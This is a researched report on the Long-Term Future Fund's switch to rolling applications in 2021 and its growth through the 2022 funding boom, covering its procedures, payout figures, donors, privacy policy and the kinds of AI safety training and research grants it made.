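# The Long-Term Future Fund's Rolling Grants and Rapid Growth, Late 2021 to 2022

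## What the fund was and how rolling applications worked

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced artificial intelligence. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and specifically of its longtermist branch, which gives great weight to the welfare of future generations. In June 2021 the fund stopped judging applications in rounds with fixed deadlines and began considering them as they came in. Its grantmaking grew several-fold over the next eighteen months, during the same boom in which the FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, opened and collapsed.

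### Purpose, money and managers

The LTFF is part of EA Funds, a platform on which donors choose a broad cause and leave the individual grants to specialists. Its sister funds cover animal welfare, global health, and the infrastructure of the effective altruism movement. In 2021 EA Funds was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that also carried out the checks on grantees. The LTFF's money came from members of the public and from institutions, chiefly Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023).

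In a public question session in December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) said its purpose was to make grants against global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics", and to spread longtermist ideas. One participant objected to the pairing of AI with pandemics, which gives pandemics too much weight. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds at the time, answered that few people applied with work on pandemics, and he shared a spreadsheet of past grants. The participant found from it that the fund had spent about nineteen dollars on AI for every dollar on pandemics, which had received $114,000 in five grants.

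The fund would pay for a wide range of things. When EA Funds called for applications in February 2021, it listed scholarships, money to free academics from teaching, direct work on AI, biosecurity and forecasting, seed money for new organisations, and "up-skilling", meaning study to prepare for later work. The law required applicants to settle on one definite project rather than several possible ones, and required each grant to benefit the public more than any individual.

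Most recipients were individuals. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained in the 2020 session that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and that many private donors disliked giving to people without charity status because the gifts were not tax-deductible. CEA was set up to make such grants, so the fund made them. His colleague Adam Gleave added that AI safety organisations could grow by perhaps 10 to 30 percent a year while still mentoring their recruits properly, and many more people than that wanted to work in the field. Grants supported some of them in the meantime, though he expected this need to fade with time.

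A handful of managers made the decisions, typically working three to ten hours a week. They were volunteers until early 2021, when they could choose to be paid as contractors at $40 an hour. EA Funds refilled the posts between December 2020 and February 2021 through a private search in its own networks. It argued that managers control large sums and that it could best judge people it or its advisers already knew. It received 66 applications from new candidates, set work tests that included a trial grant evaluation, and appointed Asya Bergal as chair and Habryka and Gleave as managers, all for two-year terms. Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy, so the fund's chair would also work for its biggest known donor of 2022. EA Funds wrote that it had considered the implications and expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides. It also appointed guest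 managers for one or more rounds at a time.

### Three deadlines a year

Under Bergal's predecessor, Matt Wage, the fund ran three rounds a year. Each round drew about 50 applications, and in 2019 and 2020 the fund granted an average of about $450,000 per round.

The older notices can mislead because they already use the word "rolling". In 2019 the fund told applicants that it would have rolling applications from then on, but this meant only that the form stayed open. The fund gave answers every three to four months, and applications that arrived after 28 June 2019 had to wait for the next batch. EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund and EA Meta Fund applications open until June 12th* (2020) uses the same word, with about four months between evaluations. Applicants could say their request was urgent, but EA Funds warned both times that it was less likely to fund anything out of cycle.

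As late as February 2021, EA Funds planned to keep using application rounds. Its call for applications listed six deadlines, the last on 2 October 2022, with decisions due 26 days after each. People who applied just before a deadline could therefore expect a quick answer, but someone who missed the 7 March 2021 deadline by a day would have waited 123 days, until 9 July. Someone who missed the October 2021 deadline by a day would have waited 151 days.

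The March 2021 round was one of the last before rolling applications began. *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (Bergal, posting as abergal, 2021) reports 129 applications, of which the managers rejected 33 at first reading and evaluated 96. They discussed each one in its own online document, linked from a shared spreadsheet. According to the fund's description of its voting a few months earlier, managers scored each proposed grant from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning no impact, and the average score decided whether to fund it. One very enthusiastic manager could therefore get a grant approved even if the others were lukewarm.

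In 2020 the fund generally paid for anything above a certain bar, without explicitly taking its bank balance into account, so the applications in a round did not compete for a fixed pot. Because the fund judged each application against that bar rather than against the others, it had little need to wait for a batch, which made the later move to rolling applications easier.

### The announcement of 17 June 2021

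Vollmer replaced application rounds with rolling applications at the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund four days after one of the old deadlines. He announced the change, writing as Jonas_ (2021), in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)*. The Animal Welfare Fund kept its rounds.

EA Funds now aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days of submission and all of them within 42. It would try to answer applications marked as time-sensitive faster, potentially within a few days. The fund did not always meet these targets. It would consider grants as small as $1,000, down from a minimum of $10,000 in 2019, and as large as $500,000 or in some cases more. Applicants could ask for an anonymous grant without a public report.

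The announcement also came with a second form, where anyone could suggest a person or an idea for the fund to support. EA Funds promised to read every suggestion but expected to follow up on only a few. The managers had already recruited some applicants themselves. In March, Vollmer had mentioned that several of that round's grants came from approaching specific people, who then filled in the ordinary form.

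News of the change spread slowly. At the start of October 2021, a couple of days before an old deadline, a prospective applicant asked in the comments on *You can talk to EA Funds before applying* whether the published dates still applied. Max Daniel, a manager of the infrastructure fund, replied that he was almost certain they did not. Around the end of that year, another reader told Vollmer that the funds' web pages still gave a schedule of February, July and November, and he corrected the pages.

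### One application, from form to bank account

An applicant started with a web form, which EA Funds reckoned in February 2021 would typically take less than a few hours. The managers then turned down the plainly unsuitable requests without a full evaluation, the step that grantmakers call desk rejection. Evidence for this step exists on both sides of the switch, and the proportions are strikingly close. In March 2021 the 33 desk rejections made up just over a quarter of the 129 applications. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 50.0 percent excluding desk rejections and 37.4 percent including them. For both to hold, about 75 percent of applications must have got past the first reading, so again roughly a quarter did not. (Managers have elsewhere guessed at higher figures, from 40 percent to more than half.)

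The chair assigned each surviving application to a manager. This was very probably true in 2021 too, because assigning work had been the chair's main extra duty since at least 2020. How managers then judged applications is better documented for the later period. In 2023, one manager guessed that they made explicit rough estimates of costs and benefits for 5 to 20 percent of grants. Another described a shortcut, which was to compare a new request with a grant that was only just worth making. If the request cost three times as much, for example, the manager asked whether three of those borderline grants would do more good.

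The next step was the budget, for which the only evidence is from 2022–23. According to Bergal and colleagues, the manager adjusted the applicant's budget for market rates and other factors, and then the chair and the director of EA Funds, Caleb Parikh, reviewed the size of the grant. For personal stipends, many managers used a rule of thumb of 70 percent of what they estimated the applicant would earn for similar work in industry in the same place. For an engineer who could expect $200,000 a year, that gives $70,000 for six months. These managers left requests near that figure alone and considered changing those far from it, more readily downwards than upwards. The rule may not have applied in 2021, because in March of that year Bergal was still hoping to have a more standardised policy on individual salaries by the next round.

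In the 2020 rounds, the whole committee voted on applications. According to a manager's answer in Linchuan Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, by then one manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair sanity-checked them. According to another answer in the same session, there were usually two or three raters, with more for large grants and those close to the funding bar. An application in autumn 2021 may have gone through the 2020 procedure, the 2023 one, or something in between.

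Rejected applicants usually learned little about why, because by spring 2021 the managers gave feedback only on a subset of applications that interested them. Successful applicants did not have to start their projects immediately. In the comments under the June announcement, an academic asked about funding that would be needed a year later, and an LTFF evaluator replied that funding a project six to twelve months in advance would be no problem.

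EA Funds described how the last two steps worked in 2021 in a reply below the announcement. Due diligence, which meant checking the grantee's details, took about a week. EA Funds then paid grants in monthly batches, which could add as many as 31 days. Grantees received the money one to six weeks after the decision, typically 3.5, though urgent payments could take only a few days if the grantee sent in the paperwork promptly. EA Funds thought the delay was tolerable because most grantees cared more about getting a definite answer than about when the money arrived.

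Under these targets and payment times, an applicant who got an answer on day 21 would be paid about six and a half weeks after applying, and the longest wait would be about twelve weeks. An applicant who had just missed the March 2021 deadline would have waited more than seventeen weeks for the decision alone.

### Why the fund gave up rounds

Bergal pushed for the change, though she believes the idea originally came from Ozzie Gooen, one of that spring's guest managers. The simplest argument for it was that people decide to leave a job or start a project on their own schedule, and a deadline three months away may be useless to them. One commenter on the June announcement, who had received LTFF money, knew of people who would have applied for a grant, found no round open, and moved on to something they considered less valuable. This evidence is anecdotal, but better evidence would be hard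 to get because a fund's statistics don't include people who never apply.

Bergal argued in 2023 that because the fund took any request at any time, it saw projects that nobody else was going to fund. Other funders either had no permanently open form or would pay only for a narrower set of things. She guessed that this had been "a pretty big boost" to the fund's impact. There is some evidence that the LTFF saw different people. In the September 2023 session, a manager who also worked at Open Philanthropy estimated that only around 10 percent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. But Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety work at that point, so the small overlap may be due as much to what the LTFF was willing to fund as to when it accepted applications.

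Rounds had suited the managers, however, because those with full-time jobs elsewhere could set aside a few busy weeks three times a year and ignore the fund in between. Rolling applications required steady hours, and managers had to track a separate deadline for each one. Bergal came to think that the switch had made an awkward arrangement worse. By September 2023 she was saying that the fund should return to rounds if it could not soon hire more full-time staff, particularly a full-time chair.

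Records of the period include announcements and question sessions, with managers' replies in the comments, and payout reports such as the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021). A public grants database later supplemented these reports. Donors' records show some of the money coming in, and managers, applicants and grantees have since written about how the fund worked in practice.

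## Applications, payouts and donors during the funding boom

In 2020, the last full year of fixed rounds, the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. These figures, which Bergal gave in 2023, are the best measure of the fund's growth because they cover applications, grants and dollars for both periods. The payout reports cover the time in between, but their periods vary in length and a few of their numbers need clarification.

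### Totals for each period

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795, all made since November 2020. Most probably came from the March 2021 round, which Bergal had expected to produce 20 to 30 grants. The fund thought it might get up to $220,000 back.

*July 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists 18 grantees and $982,469 in grants. It first listed a $572,000 grant for a forecasting tournament, but another donor covered $372,000 of that. The total must include only the remaining $200,000, because otherwise the listed grants would come to more than $1.2 million.

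For the rest of the year, *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists 34 grantees and payments of $2,081,577. Its header gives $2,123,577, which is $42,000 more, without explanation. The report also dates the payments from August in one line and from July in another. Neither discrepancy is large enough to matter here.

Bergal and colleagues then reported 327 grants and $12.16 million in payouts for January 2022 to April 2023. This period includes the whole March-to-March year, so the two totals cannot be added. They also reported that applications averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

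| Period | Applications | Grants | Paid out | Average grant | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3M | $38,000 | 16% |
| November 2020 to spring 2021 | 129 (March round) | 27 | $1,650,795 | $61,000 | 21% |
| To July 2021 | not reported | 18 | $982,469 | $55,000 | – |
| July or August to December 2021 | about 210 | 34 | $2,081,577 | $61,000 | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1M | $35,000 | 30% |
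| January 2022 to April 2023 | about 1,190 | 327 | $12.16M | $37,000 | 28% |

The two approximate application counts are the monthly averages multiplied by the number of months. The last column is grants divided by all applications, including desk rejections. It is rough for 2021 because some people who applied late in one period would have been paid in the next.

The average grant rose to around $60,000 in 2021 and then fell. A few large awards explain much of this. The December 2021 report includes three grants of $250,000 or more, and without them its average drops to about $41,000.

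### What made up the sevenfold growth

The amount a fund pays out equals the number of applications, times the share it funds, times the average grant. Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, applications rose by a factor of 4.16, the share funded rose by a factor of 1.86 (from 16 to 30 percent), and the average grant fell to 0.90 of its earlier size. Together, these changes imply that payouts grew by a factor of about 7.0.

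If the fund had received 878 applications but still approved only 16 percent of them, with an average grant of $38,000, it would have made about 141 grants worth $5.4 million. Raising the approval rate to 30 percent increases this to 263 grants and $10.1 million, and the smaller average grant then reduces the total by about $1 million. The extra applications were therefore the largest factor in the growth in payouts, though the higher approval rate also added several million dollars.

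The starting figure is slightly uncertain because the May 2021 report put 2020 spending at $1.4 million rather than $1.3 million, which would make the growth 6.5-fold. "March 2022 to March 2023" could mean twelve months or thirteen, but the monthly averages suggest twelve. Ten months at 69 applications and two at 90 make 870, close to the reported 878, while a thirteenth month at 90 would make 960.

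It is less clear why the fund approved a larger share. The applications may have been better, or the fund may have been less strict. In March 2021, after the fund had changed managers and adopted a new way of discussing grants, Bergal (posting as abergal) wrote that she had kept close track of the decisions and thought the old team would have made similar ones. She attributed the extra spending mostly to the number of applications, and much less to any improvement in their average quality. The average request had also grown, from about $50,000 in the comparable round of April 2019 to about $80,000, partly because people were asking for higher salaries.

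That was before most of the rise in the share funded. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants made earlier that year, assuming that the managers' ratings were consistent over time. Removing 28 percent of all 263 grants leaves 189, or 22 percent of applications. This overstates the cut, since some of the 263 had already cleared the new bar, but the result is still higher than the 16 percent of 2020. So the fund would probably have approved a larger share than in 2020 even at its stricter 2023 standard. It is unclear whether that standard was lower than the one in 2020, because the payout reports do not compare them.

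### Why the reported acceptance rate is higher

The 30 percent in this calculation is lower than the 37.4 percent acceptance rate that Bergal and colleagues gave for January 2022 to April 2023, which also includes desk rejections. The different periods do not explain the gap, because the extra months would lower the overall rate to 28 percent. Those months add 64 grants and, going by the monthly averages, about 310 applications, a success rate of about 21 percent.

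Unpaid grants are also too few to explain the 37.4 percent approval rate. At that rate, the fund would have approved about 444 of roughly 1,190 applications, 117 more than it paid. It recommended $13.0 million over those sixteen months and paid $12.16 million, a difference of about 23 grants at the average grant size.

The published rate may have excluded withdrawn or undecided applications. Two periods may also have been mixed up, since 327 grants are 37.4 percent of about 874 applications, very close to the 878 that Bergal counted for the shorter period. This could easily be a coincidence, and there is not enough information in the sources to tell.

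The December 2021 report has a similar discrepancy. It gives an acceptance rate of 54 percent excluding desk rejections, but 34 grants from about 210 applications is 16 percent. Even if the managers had desk-rejected a quarter of the applications, as they did in March 2021, the rate among the rest would have been about 22 percent. The 30 percent figure is safer for comparisons with 2020 because it is also calculated by dividing grants by applications.

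### The donors

In March 2021 the fund was about to spend most of its balance on a single grant round. A reader asked Bergal why Open Philanthropy did not give it a million dollars a year, and she replied that the fund would probably approach large institutions if it remained short of money. The fund had just applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

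The LTFF had asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for $1 million to $1.5 million and got $675,000 from Tallinn, according to SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). In the second half of the year, Tallinn's grant of $1,417,000 to the LTFF was the largest in SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

To decide its grants, SFF asks several people, called recommenders, to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. The donors then choose how far to rely on each recommender. SFF designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if others are not. Habryka, an LTFF manager, was one of the six recommenders in the round that produced the $1,417,000. The announcement does not show how he or anyone else rated the LTFF, or whether he took part in that decision.

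Open Philanthropy gave $2,583,000 at about the same time. The Long-Term Future Fund listed this and the second SFF grant as two large grants received at the end of 2021. The two total exactly $4 million, so Open Philanthropy may have been topping the fund up to an agreed target. Bergal wrote that the fund had sought the money to make every grant it thought worthwhile. She also guessed that small donors would no longer be able to give enough, and that the fund would rely mainly on larger ones.

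Adding the LTFF's end-of-2021 grant to the February 2022 award would probably count some of Open Philanthropy's money twice. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* records an award of $7,783,000 in February 2022, made up of two grants over two years for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, but does not divide the sum between them. Subtracting the LTFF's end-of-2021 grant of $2,583,000 leaves exactly $5,200,000, which looks very much like the infrastructure fund's part. The round number is good evidence, though not proof, that the end-of-2021 grant and the LTFF's part of the February 2022 award are the same money recorded under two dates.

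A grant of $2,583,000 seems too small to account for Open Philanthropy's 45 percent share of the fund's money in 2022. It would be 45 percent of only $5.7 million, but the fund probably paid out around $9 million that year, judging by its average spending over the sixteen months. Open Philanthropy may have given more than that one grant, or the fund may have spent money it had received earlier. Open Philanthropy also lists two grants totalling $3,150,000 for the two funds and their operating costs, but not how much went to the LTFF. According to Open Philanthropy, a separate $4,929,000 went to the infrastructure fund alone, so it does not belong in the LTFF's total.

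The donors of the other 55 percent are mostly unknown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grants to the LTFF in either of its 2022 rounds, and its next grant was $692,000 in the second half of 2023. Some of the $1,417,000 from late 2021 may have counted as 2022 money, and members of the public were still donating.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, when FTX was one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. FTX planned to give away about $100 million a year through it and spoke of $1 billion. The fund had much the same interests as the LTFF, including AI safety and protection against pandemics. It held an open call for applications with a deadline of 21 March. It also used regranting, in which a funder lets selected outsiders find projects and recommend grants. It was later rumoured to have had between 100 and 200 regrantors.

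The Longterm Wiki's summary of a news article puts the other funder's giving at $132 million across 262 grants. By that count, it made about the same number of grants as the LTFF did in the year to March 2023, but gave more than fourteen times as much money. Its average grant was about $504,000, compared with the LTFF's $35,000. The two funders overlapped in subject, but the LTFF usually made much smaller grants.

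FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Some researchers never received money they had been promised, and at least one had to abandon a PhD at Cambridge.

There is no direct evidence that FTX money passed through the LTFF. The payout reports name SFF and Open Philanthropy as donors but not FTX, although they do not list every donor. The best clue is a repayment by Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that by then housed EA Funds. Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that the charities had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures also housed other projects, so the repayment does not show whether any of the money had gone to the LTFF.

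### After the collapse

The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for work on the long-term future. Applications rose by about 30 percent, from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. Even with the higher bar, the fund paid out about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, compared with an average of about $760,000 a month over the sixteen months to April.

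The fund could not sustain this for long. On 3 July 2023 it had $992,870.53 left, about one month's spending, and wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. The managers paused roughly the weakest 40 percent of the grants that had met its standard for funding. Some good applications therefore had to wait for donations, which had not been usual for the fund.

That summer, EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy, instead of making a fixed grant, would give two dollars for every dollar that others donated over the next six months, up to $3.5 million for each fund. By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or about $3.3 million after matching, according to Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers (Linch, 2023). He thought this had eased the shortage for those six months, though the fund could still have made good use of more. EA Funds has since closed the LTFF, and the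 fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the managers' decision to step back as the reason.

### How much the boom explains

The LTFF's growth was well under way before the Future Fund opened, so the Future Fund cannot have started it. The three payout reports for 2021 total $4.7 million over about fourteen months, which is roughly $4 million a year, or three times the 2020 figure. The infrastructure fund was growing too. Vollmer wrote in April 2021 that its applications had doubled since the previous round, and Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, in *September-December 2021*, reported 68 grants worth $2,445,941 in those four months.

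Rolling applications came before the Future Fund, but they don't explain the start of the growth either. The March 2021 round, held under the old system, drew 129 applications. If these had built up over about four months, people were already submitting about 32 a month, compared with an average of 35 after the switch. Vollmer attributed that spring's increase to EA Funds doing much more promotion and encouraging more people to apply.

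Applications rose most sharply in 2022, when the monthly average nearly doubled from 35 to 69. The boom may explain this, since generous funding could have persuaded more people to try working in the field. The switch to rolling applications may also have had a delayed effect, because EA Funds' web pages still showed the old schedule around the end of 2021. Both changes were affecting applicants at the same time, so we cannot separate their effects using monthly averages.

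Applications rose to 90 a month after the collapse, when they should have fallen if people had applied mainly because money was plentiful. Bergal, however, thought that the collapse itself had brought the fund more applications. This makes sense, because people who had lost a grant, or who would have applied to the Future Fund, had fewer funders to apply to. The boom may have drawn them into the field, and its end may then have sent them to the LTFF. Public concern about AI was also growing quickly in early 2023, which could have increased applications regardless of what happened to FTX.

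Plentiful money probably explains some of the rise in the share of applications funded, from 16 to 30 percent. The large grants the fund received in late 2021 were meant to let it pay for everything above its bar, and it approved a much larger share of applications the following year. When money became scarce, it raised the bar. There is much less evidence that plentiful money caused the fourfold rise in the number of applications.

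## What the list of grants shows about AI safety training and research

Individual grants show where the extra money went in 2022, but the fund explained far fewer of its decisions that year than it had before, and published only one line on most grants. In the July 2021 report by Bergal and colleagues, the managers had written at least a paragraph on every grant, including their doubts. For example, Evan Hubinger, then one of the managers, called a $100,000 grant for a part-time PhD "quite marginal" and listed reasons why it might be a bad idea.

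### Privacy and the end of detailed reports

On 13 November 2021, Bergal and Vollmer (posting as abergal and Jonas_, 2021) announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that public reports were now explicitly optional. Applicants could already ask to avoid them. Opting out would very rarely affect the decision for individuals and new organisations, but it might slightly lower an established organisation's chance of funding. If EA Funds was uncomfortable making a grant privately, it might ask to pass the application to private donors.

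Bergal wrote in the comments that several people had told the fund they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Some worried about future employers, and others might want money for mental health support without that being widely known. She hoped the LTFF would become a default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought that funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency.

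Donors objected that they had no way to judge grants they couldn't see. One of them, Devon Fritz, doubted that paying for personal mental health support was among the best ways to improve the long-term future and pointed out that he would never know if the fund was doing it. He suggested publishing totals by type of grant, without names. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of being counted in even very broad categories.

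Caleb Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, told another worried donor in April 2022 that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders so that donors' money did not go to projects they knew little about. Later figures are hard to reconcile with this. According to Bergal and colleagues, from January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees with grants totaling $1.41 million asked not to be included in public reports, and the fund referred only two applications to other funders. The unreported grants made up 11 percent of the money the fund recommended.

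Parikh also said that EA Funds mostly suited donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgment. Another commenter replied that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, was recommending these funds to "most people", who were unlikely to have formed a view of the managers. This seems to me the stronger objection, since under the privacy policy donors had to trust the managers in a way they had not been told about in the marketing.

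The unreported grants averaged only about $27,000, and someone replying to critics of the late report guessed that most went to individuals who didn't want their incomes to turn up in a Google search. A manager suggested letting donors restrict their gifts to public grants. A commenter answered that this would change little, because the fund could use its unrestricted money for the private grants.

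Detailed reports lapsed because the managers ran out of time. In their December 2021 report, Bergal and colleagues attributed the shorter explanations to more grants and limited hours. Even with the shorter explanations, the Long-Term Future Fund did not post that report on the Effective Altruism Forum until 18 August 2022.

Two months later, in *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database*, Parikh (posting as calebp, 2022) opened a searchable list giving the fund, grantee, amount and a short summary of each public grant. He thought the old reports were excellent but preferred managers to spend their time evaluating applications. He warned that EA Funds was still testing the database and that some entries might be wrong.

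The late report came out in the summer of 2023 and covered sixteen months. It has longer explanations for 15 grants, but only four of those grants date from 2022, and none of the four was for upskilling.

### What the fund paid for in 2022

When a reader asked how the fund's grants divided by subject, a manager said he had no good breakdown. The list in the late report makes a rough one possible. It contains 186 grants with decision dates in 2022, totaling $7.57 million. Zhang put the year's total at about 250 grants and $10 million, so the list covers about three quarters of the grants and of the money.

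The table below sorts these grants by their one-line descriptions, using the first of these categories that fits:

- Training programmes: money for someone running a course, camp, fellowship or internship scheme for a group.
- Degree support: money to start or finish a degree in any subject.
- Upskilling: money for an individual to study, take a course or prepare for a new career.
- AI safety research: money for individuals and small teams, including equipment and computing.
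- AI governance, biosecurity and other: whatever remains, by subject.

Six AI grants are in a separate row. Five have descriptions that mention both study and research, and the sixth, "Investigate AI alignment options", could mean either. Four of the grants also appear in the report's longer explanations, but each counts only once here. Several people received two different grants, which count separately.

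| Type of grant | Grants | Total | Median | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 64 | $2,494,333 | $25,200 | 33% |
| Training programmes | 12 | $1,271,303 | $70,600 | 17% |
| Upskilling | 30 | $602,467 | $8,700 | 8% |
| Degree support | 16 | $486,402 | $15,800 | 6% |
| AI governance | 5 | $416,887 | $5,100 | 6% |
| Biosecurity | 13 | $252,475 | $11,400 | 3% |
| Study and research mixed, or unclear | 6 | $201,328 | $33,800 | 3% |
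| Other | 40 | $1,841,863 | $26,600 | 24% |
| All | 186 | $7,567,058 | $20,400 | 100% |

Upskilling grants were common but small. If all six mixed or unclear grants count as upskilling, the category grows to 36 grants and $803,795, and its median rises to $12,800. If they count as research instead, research grows to 70 grants and about $2.7 million, and its median barely changes. If upskilling includes those six plus three research grants whose descriptions mention testing the person's fit or getting an overview of the field, it reaches 39 grants and about $956,000, which is still only 13 percent of the money.

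Training in a wider sense was a much bigger part of the fund's work. Upskilling, degrees, training programmes and the six mixed grants total 64 grants and $2.56 million, almost exactly the amount that went to AI safety research. The fund was clearly spending about as much on training researchers as on research, though the closeness of the match is partly luck, since it depends on how the mixed grants are classified.

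The governance figures are less informative. A single grant of $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI makes up 96 percent of that row, and five small or medium-sized governance grants are listed elsewhere in the table because they paid for training or degrees.

The "Other" category includes projects such as a large conference ($250,000), the prediction market platform Manifold ($200,000) and a novel. It also includes 11 grants, worth about $530,000, that supported AI safety less directly, through outreach, events, assistants and health coaching for researchers. If these are counted, about three quarters of the listed money went to AI-related work. That was roughly 21 times the amount for biosecurity, close to the 19-to-1 ratio in the fund's grants up to 2020.

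### Paying people to study

Upskilling grants varied widely in size. Amrita Nair received $1,000, or about $330 a month, for three months of study to test whether AI safety suited her. Simon Möller received $65,000, or about $10,800 a month, to spend six months working through a curriculum by the AI researcher Jacob Hilton and completing a project. Chu Chen received $96,000, or $8,000 a month, for a year of upskilling in technical alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

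Some of the smallest grants covered only a fee. For example, one person got $1,400 to extend an online course in reinforcement learning, and another got $745 to take part in ML Safety Scholars, a training programme in machine learning safety.

The fund had been making these grants since at least early 2019. A manager remarked that it had made them for only one or two years, but when a commenter pointed to the early examples, he corrected himself to say that only the large quantity was recent. Under the same sorting rules, five of the 52 grants in the July and December 2021 reports were for upskilling, or about 10 percent, compared with 16 percent in 2022. The share may have risen a little, but the number of upskilling grants grew mostly because the fund made many more grants of every kind.

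The best explanation of why the fund made such grants comes from July 2021, when Hubinger recommended $27,645 for Andrei Alexandru to take a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. Alexandru was a software engineer who wanted to move into AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had already paid for him to study AI on his own. Hubinger wrote that he was "generally in favor of funding most applications of this form", meaning requests from people who shared the fund's aims and wanted skills or a credential in machine learning. He ended up with a similar view of this application. Alexandru did not yet know much about AI safety, but Hubinger thought that the field badly needed researchers, that Alexandru had a reasonable chance of doing good work, and that nothing suggested he would harm the field.

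Hubinger was therefore mainly checking for reasons to reject an applicant. This is a sensible way to fund beginners if the grants are small and a few very good researchers can justify the money spent on many who leave. It also makes an upskilling grant weak evidence that a manager thought the recipient was exceptional.

Later in 2021, Bergal approved a larger grant that she was more wary of, $250,000 for a four-year undergraduate degree in biology at the University of California San Diego. She thought a good university would help the student's career and bring him closer to others working on the same problems. But she worried that paying for undergraduate degrees was "unusually likely to attract applicants who feign interest" in a cause.

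Charity law was another obstacle. In late 2021 the managers approved $60,000 for Peter Hartree, who had worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, to spend six months on independent study and special projects. They referred the grant to a private donor because the public benefit of "independent study" is sometimes hard to prove. By August 2022 the fund's own list included two grants for independent study of alignment, of $35,625 and $8,333. At the fund's lawyers' request, the late report included a note explaining that paying people to learn about catastrophic risks, and perhaps change careers, served its charitable purpose.

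### From training programmes to research stipends

The largest training grant was $316,000 in June 2022 for MATS, an eight-week programme that matches new alignment researchers with mentors. The fund also paid $27,000 retroactively for managing the programme's first two rounds. Parikh wrote that junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research when MATS began, and that many of those were informal, sometimes arranged through cold emails. MATS started with seven mentors and had 15 by the time of the late report. It generally received many more qualified applicants than it could take.

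Parikh also noticed a drawback of MATS, which was that its scholars had fewer natural routes into managed jobs than interns at research organisations, who may move into a job where they interned. Many scholars came to the LTFF for money to work independently. Such grants appear on the list within months. In September and October 2022 the fund gave four scholars grants of $40,000 to $100,000, totalling $238,000, to continue their research. Three more grants followed in March and April 2023, including $167,480 for a team of four looking for ways to detect dishonesty in AI systems.

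These seven grants total about $461,000, more than the $343,000 the fund gave to MATS itself. This total may be too low, because it includes only grants whose descriptions mention continuing from MATS. The fund also paid one of the first mentors, John Wentworth, $180,000 for a year of his own research. Supporting a training programme created later requests for stipends, which is one way growth in one year could lead to more applications the next.

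The managers did not consider independent research ideal. When Thomas Larsen recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom in early 2023, he wrote that working at an organisation is generally more productive, and he encouraged Bloom to apply to several. The jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one, and Larsen thought it was worth paying him to work alone if he didn't.

### Setting stipends at 70 percent of industry pay

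Under the managers' 70 percent rule of thumb, someone who could earn $150,000 a year in industry would get $105,000 for a year's grant, or $52,500 for six months. If the managers applied the rule strictly to Möller and Chen, they must have expected Möller to earn about $186,000 in industry and Chen about $137,000. Nair's $1,000 cannot have come from this calculation and more likely reflects how little she asked for, since managers were less inclined to raise a request than to cut one.

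Habryka described the rule as a compromise between stipends so low that talented people would go into industry and stipends so high that they would attract people hoping for easy money with little supervision. Parikh added that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and that a grant came without health insurance, an office or much security.

Habryka also thought self-employed people should generally be paid 20 to 40 percent more than employees to cover such costs. On that basis, a grantee would need $180,000 to $210,000 to match a $150,000 job, and a $105,000 stipend is between half and three fifths of that amount.

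One reader thought the fund should have compared its pay with academic salaries, because most individual grantees seemed to be doing academic research, and linked to the University of California's salary scale for professors. The reply was that professors receive much of their reward in prestige and job security, while the fund, like industry, could pay only in money. Others added that the scale covered cheaper campuses than Berkeley, and that professors can often earn more by consulting.

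A manager then conceded that famous professors were a poor comparison, because most grantees were at the level of graduate students, postdocs or early-career professors. This weakens the fund's case a little, since graduate students and postdocs usually earn much less than professors. The better defence of the rule is that grantees could leave for industry, but this applies only to those who could get an industry job, and people still learning the basics may not have been able to.

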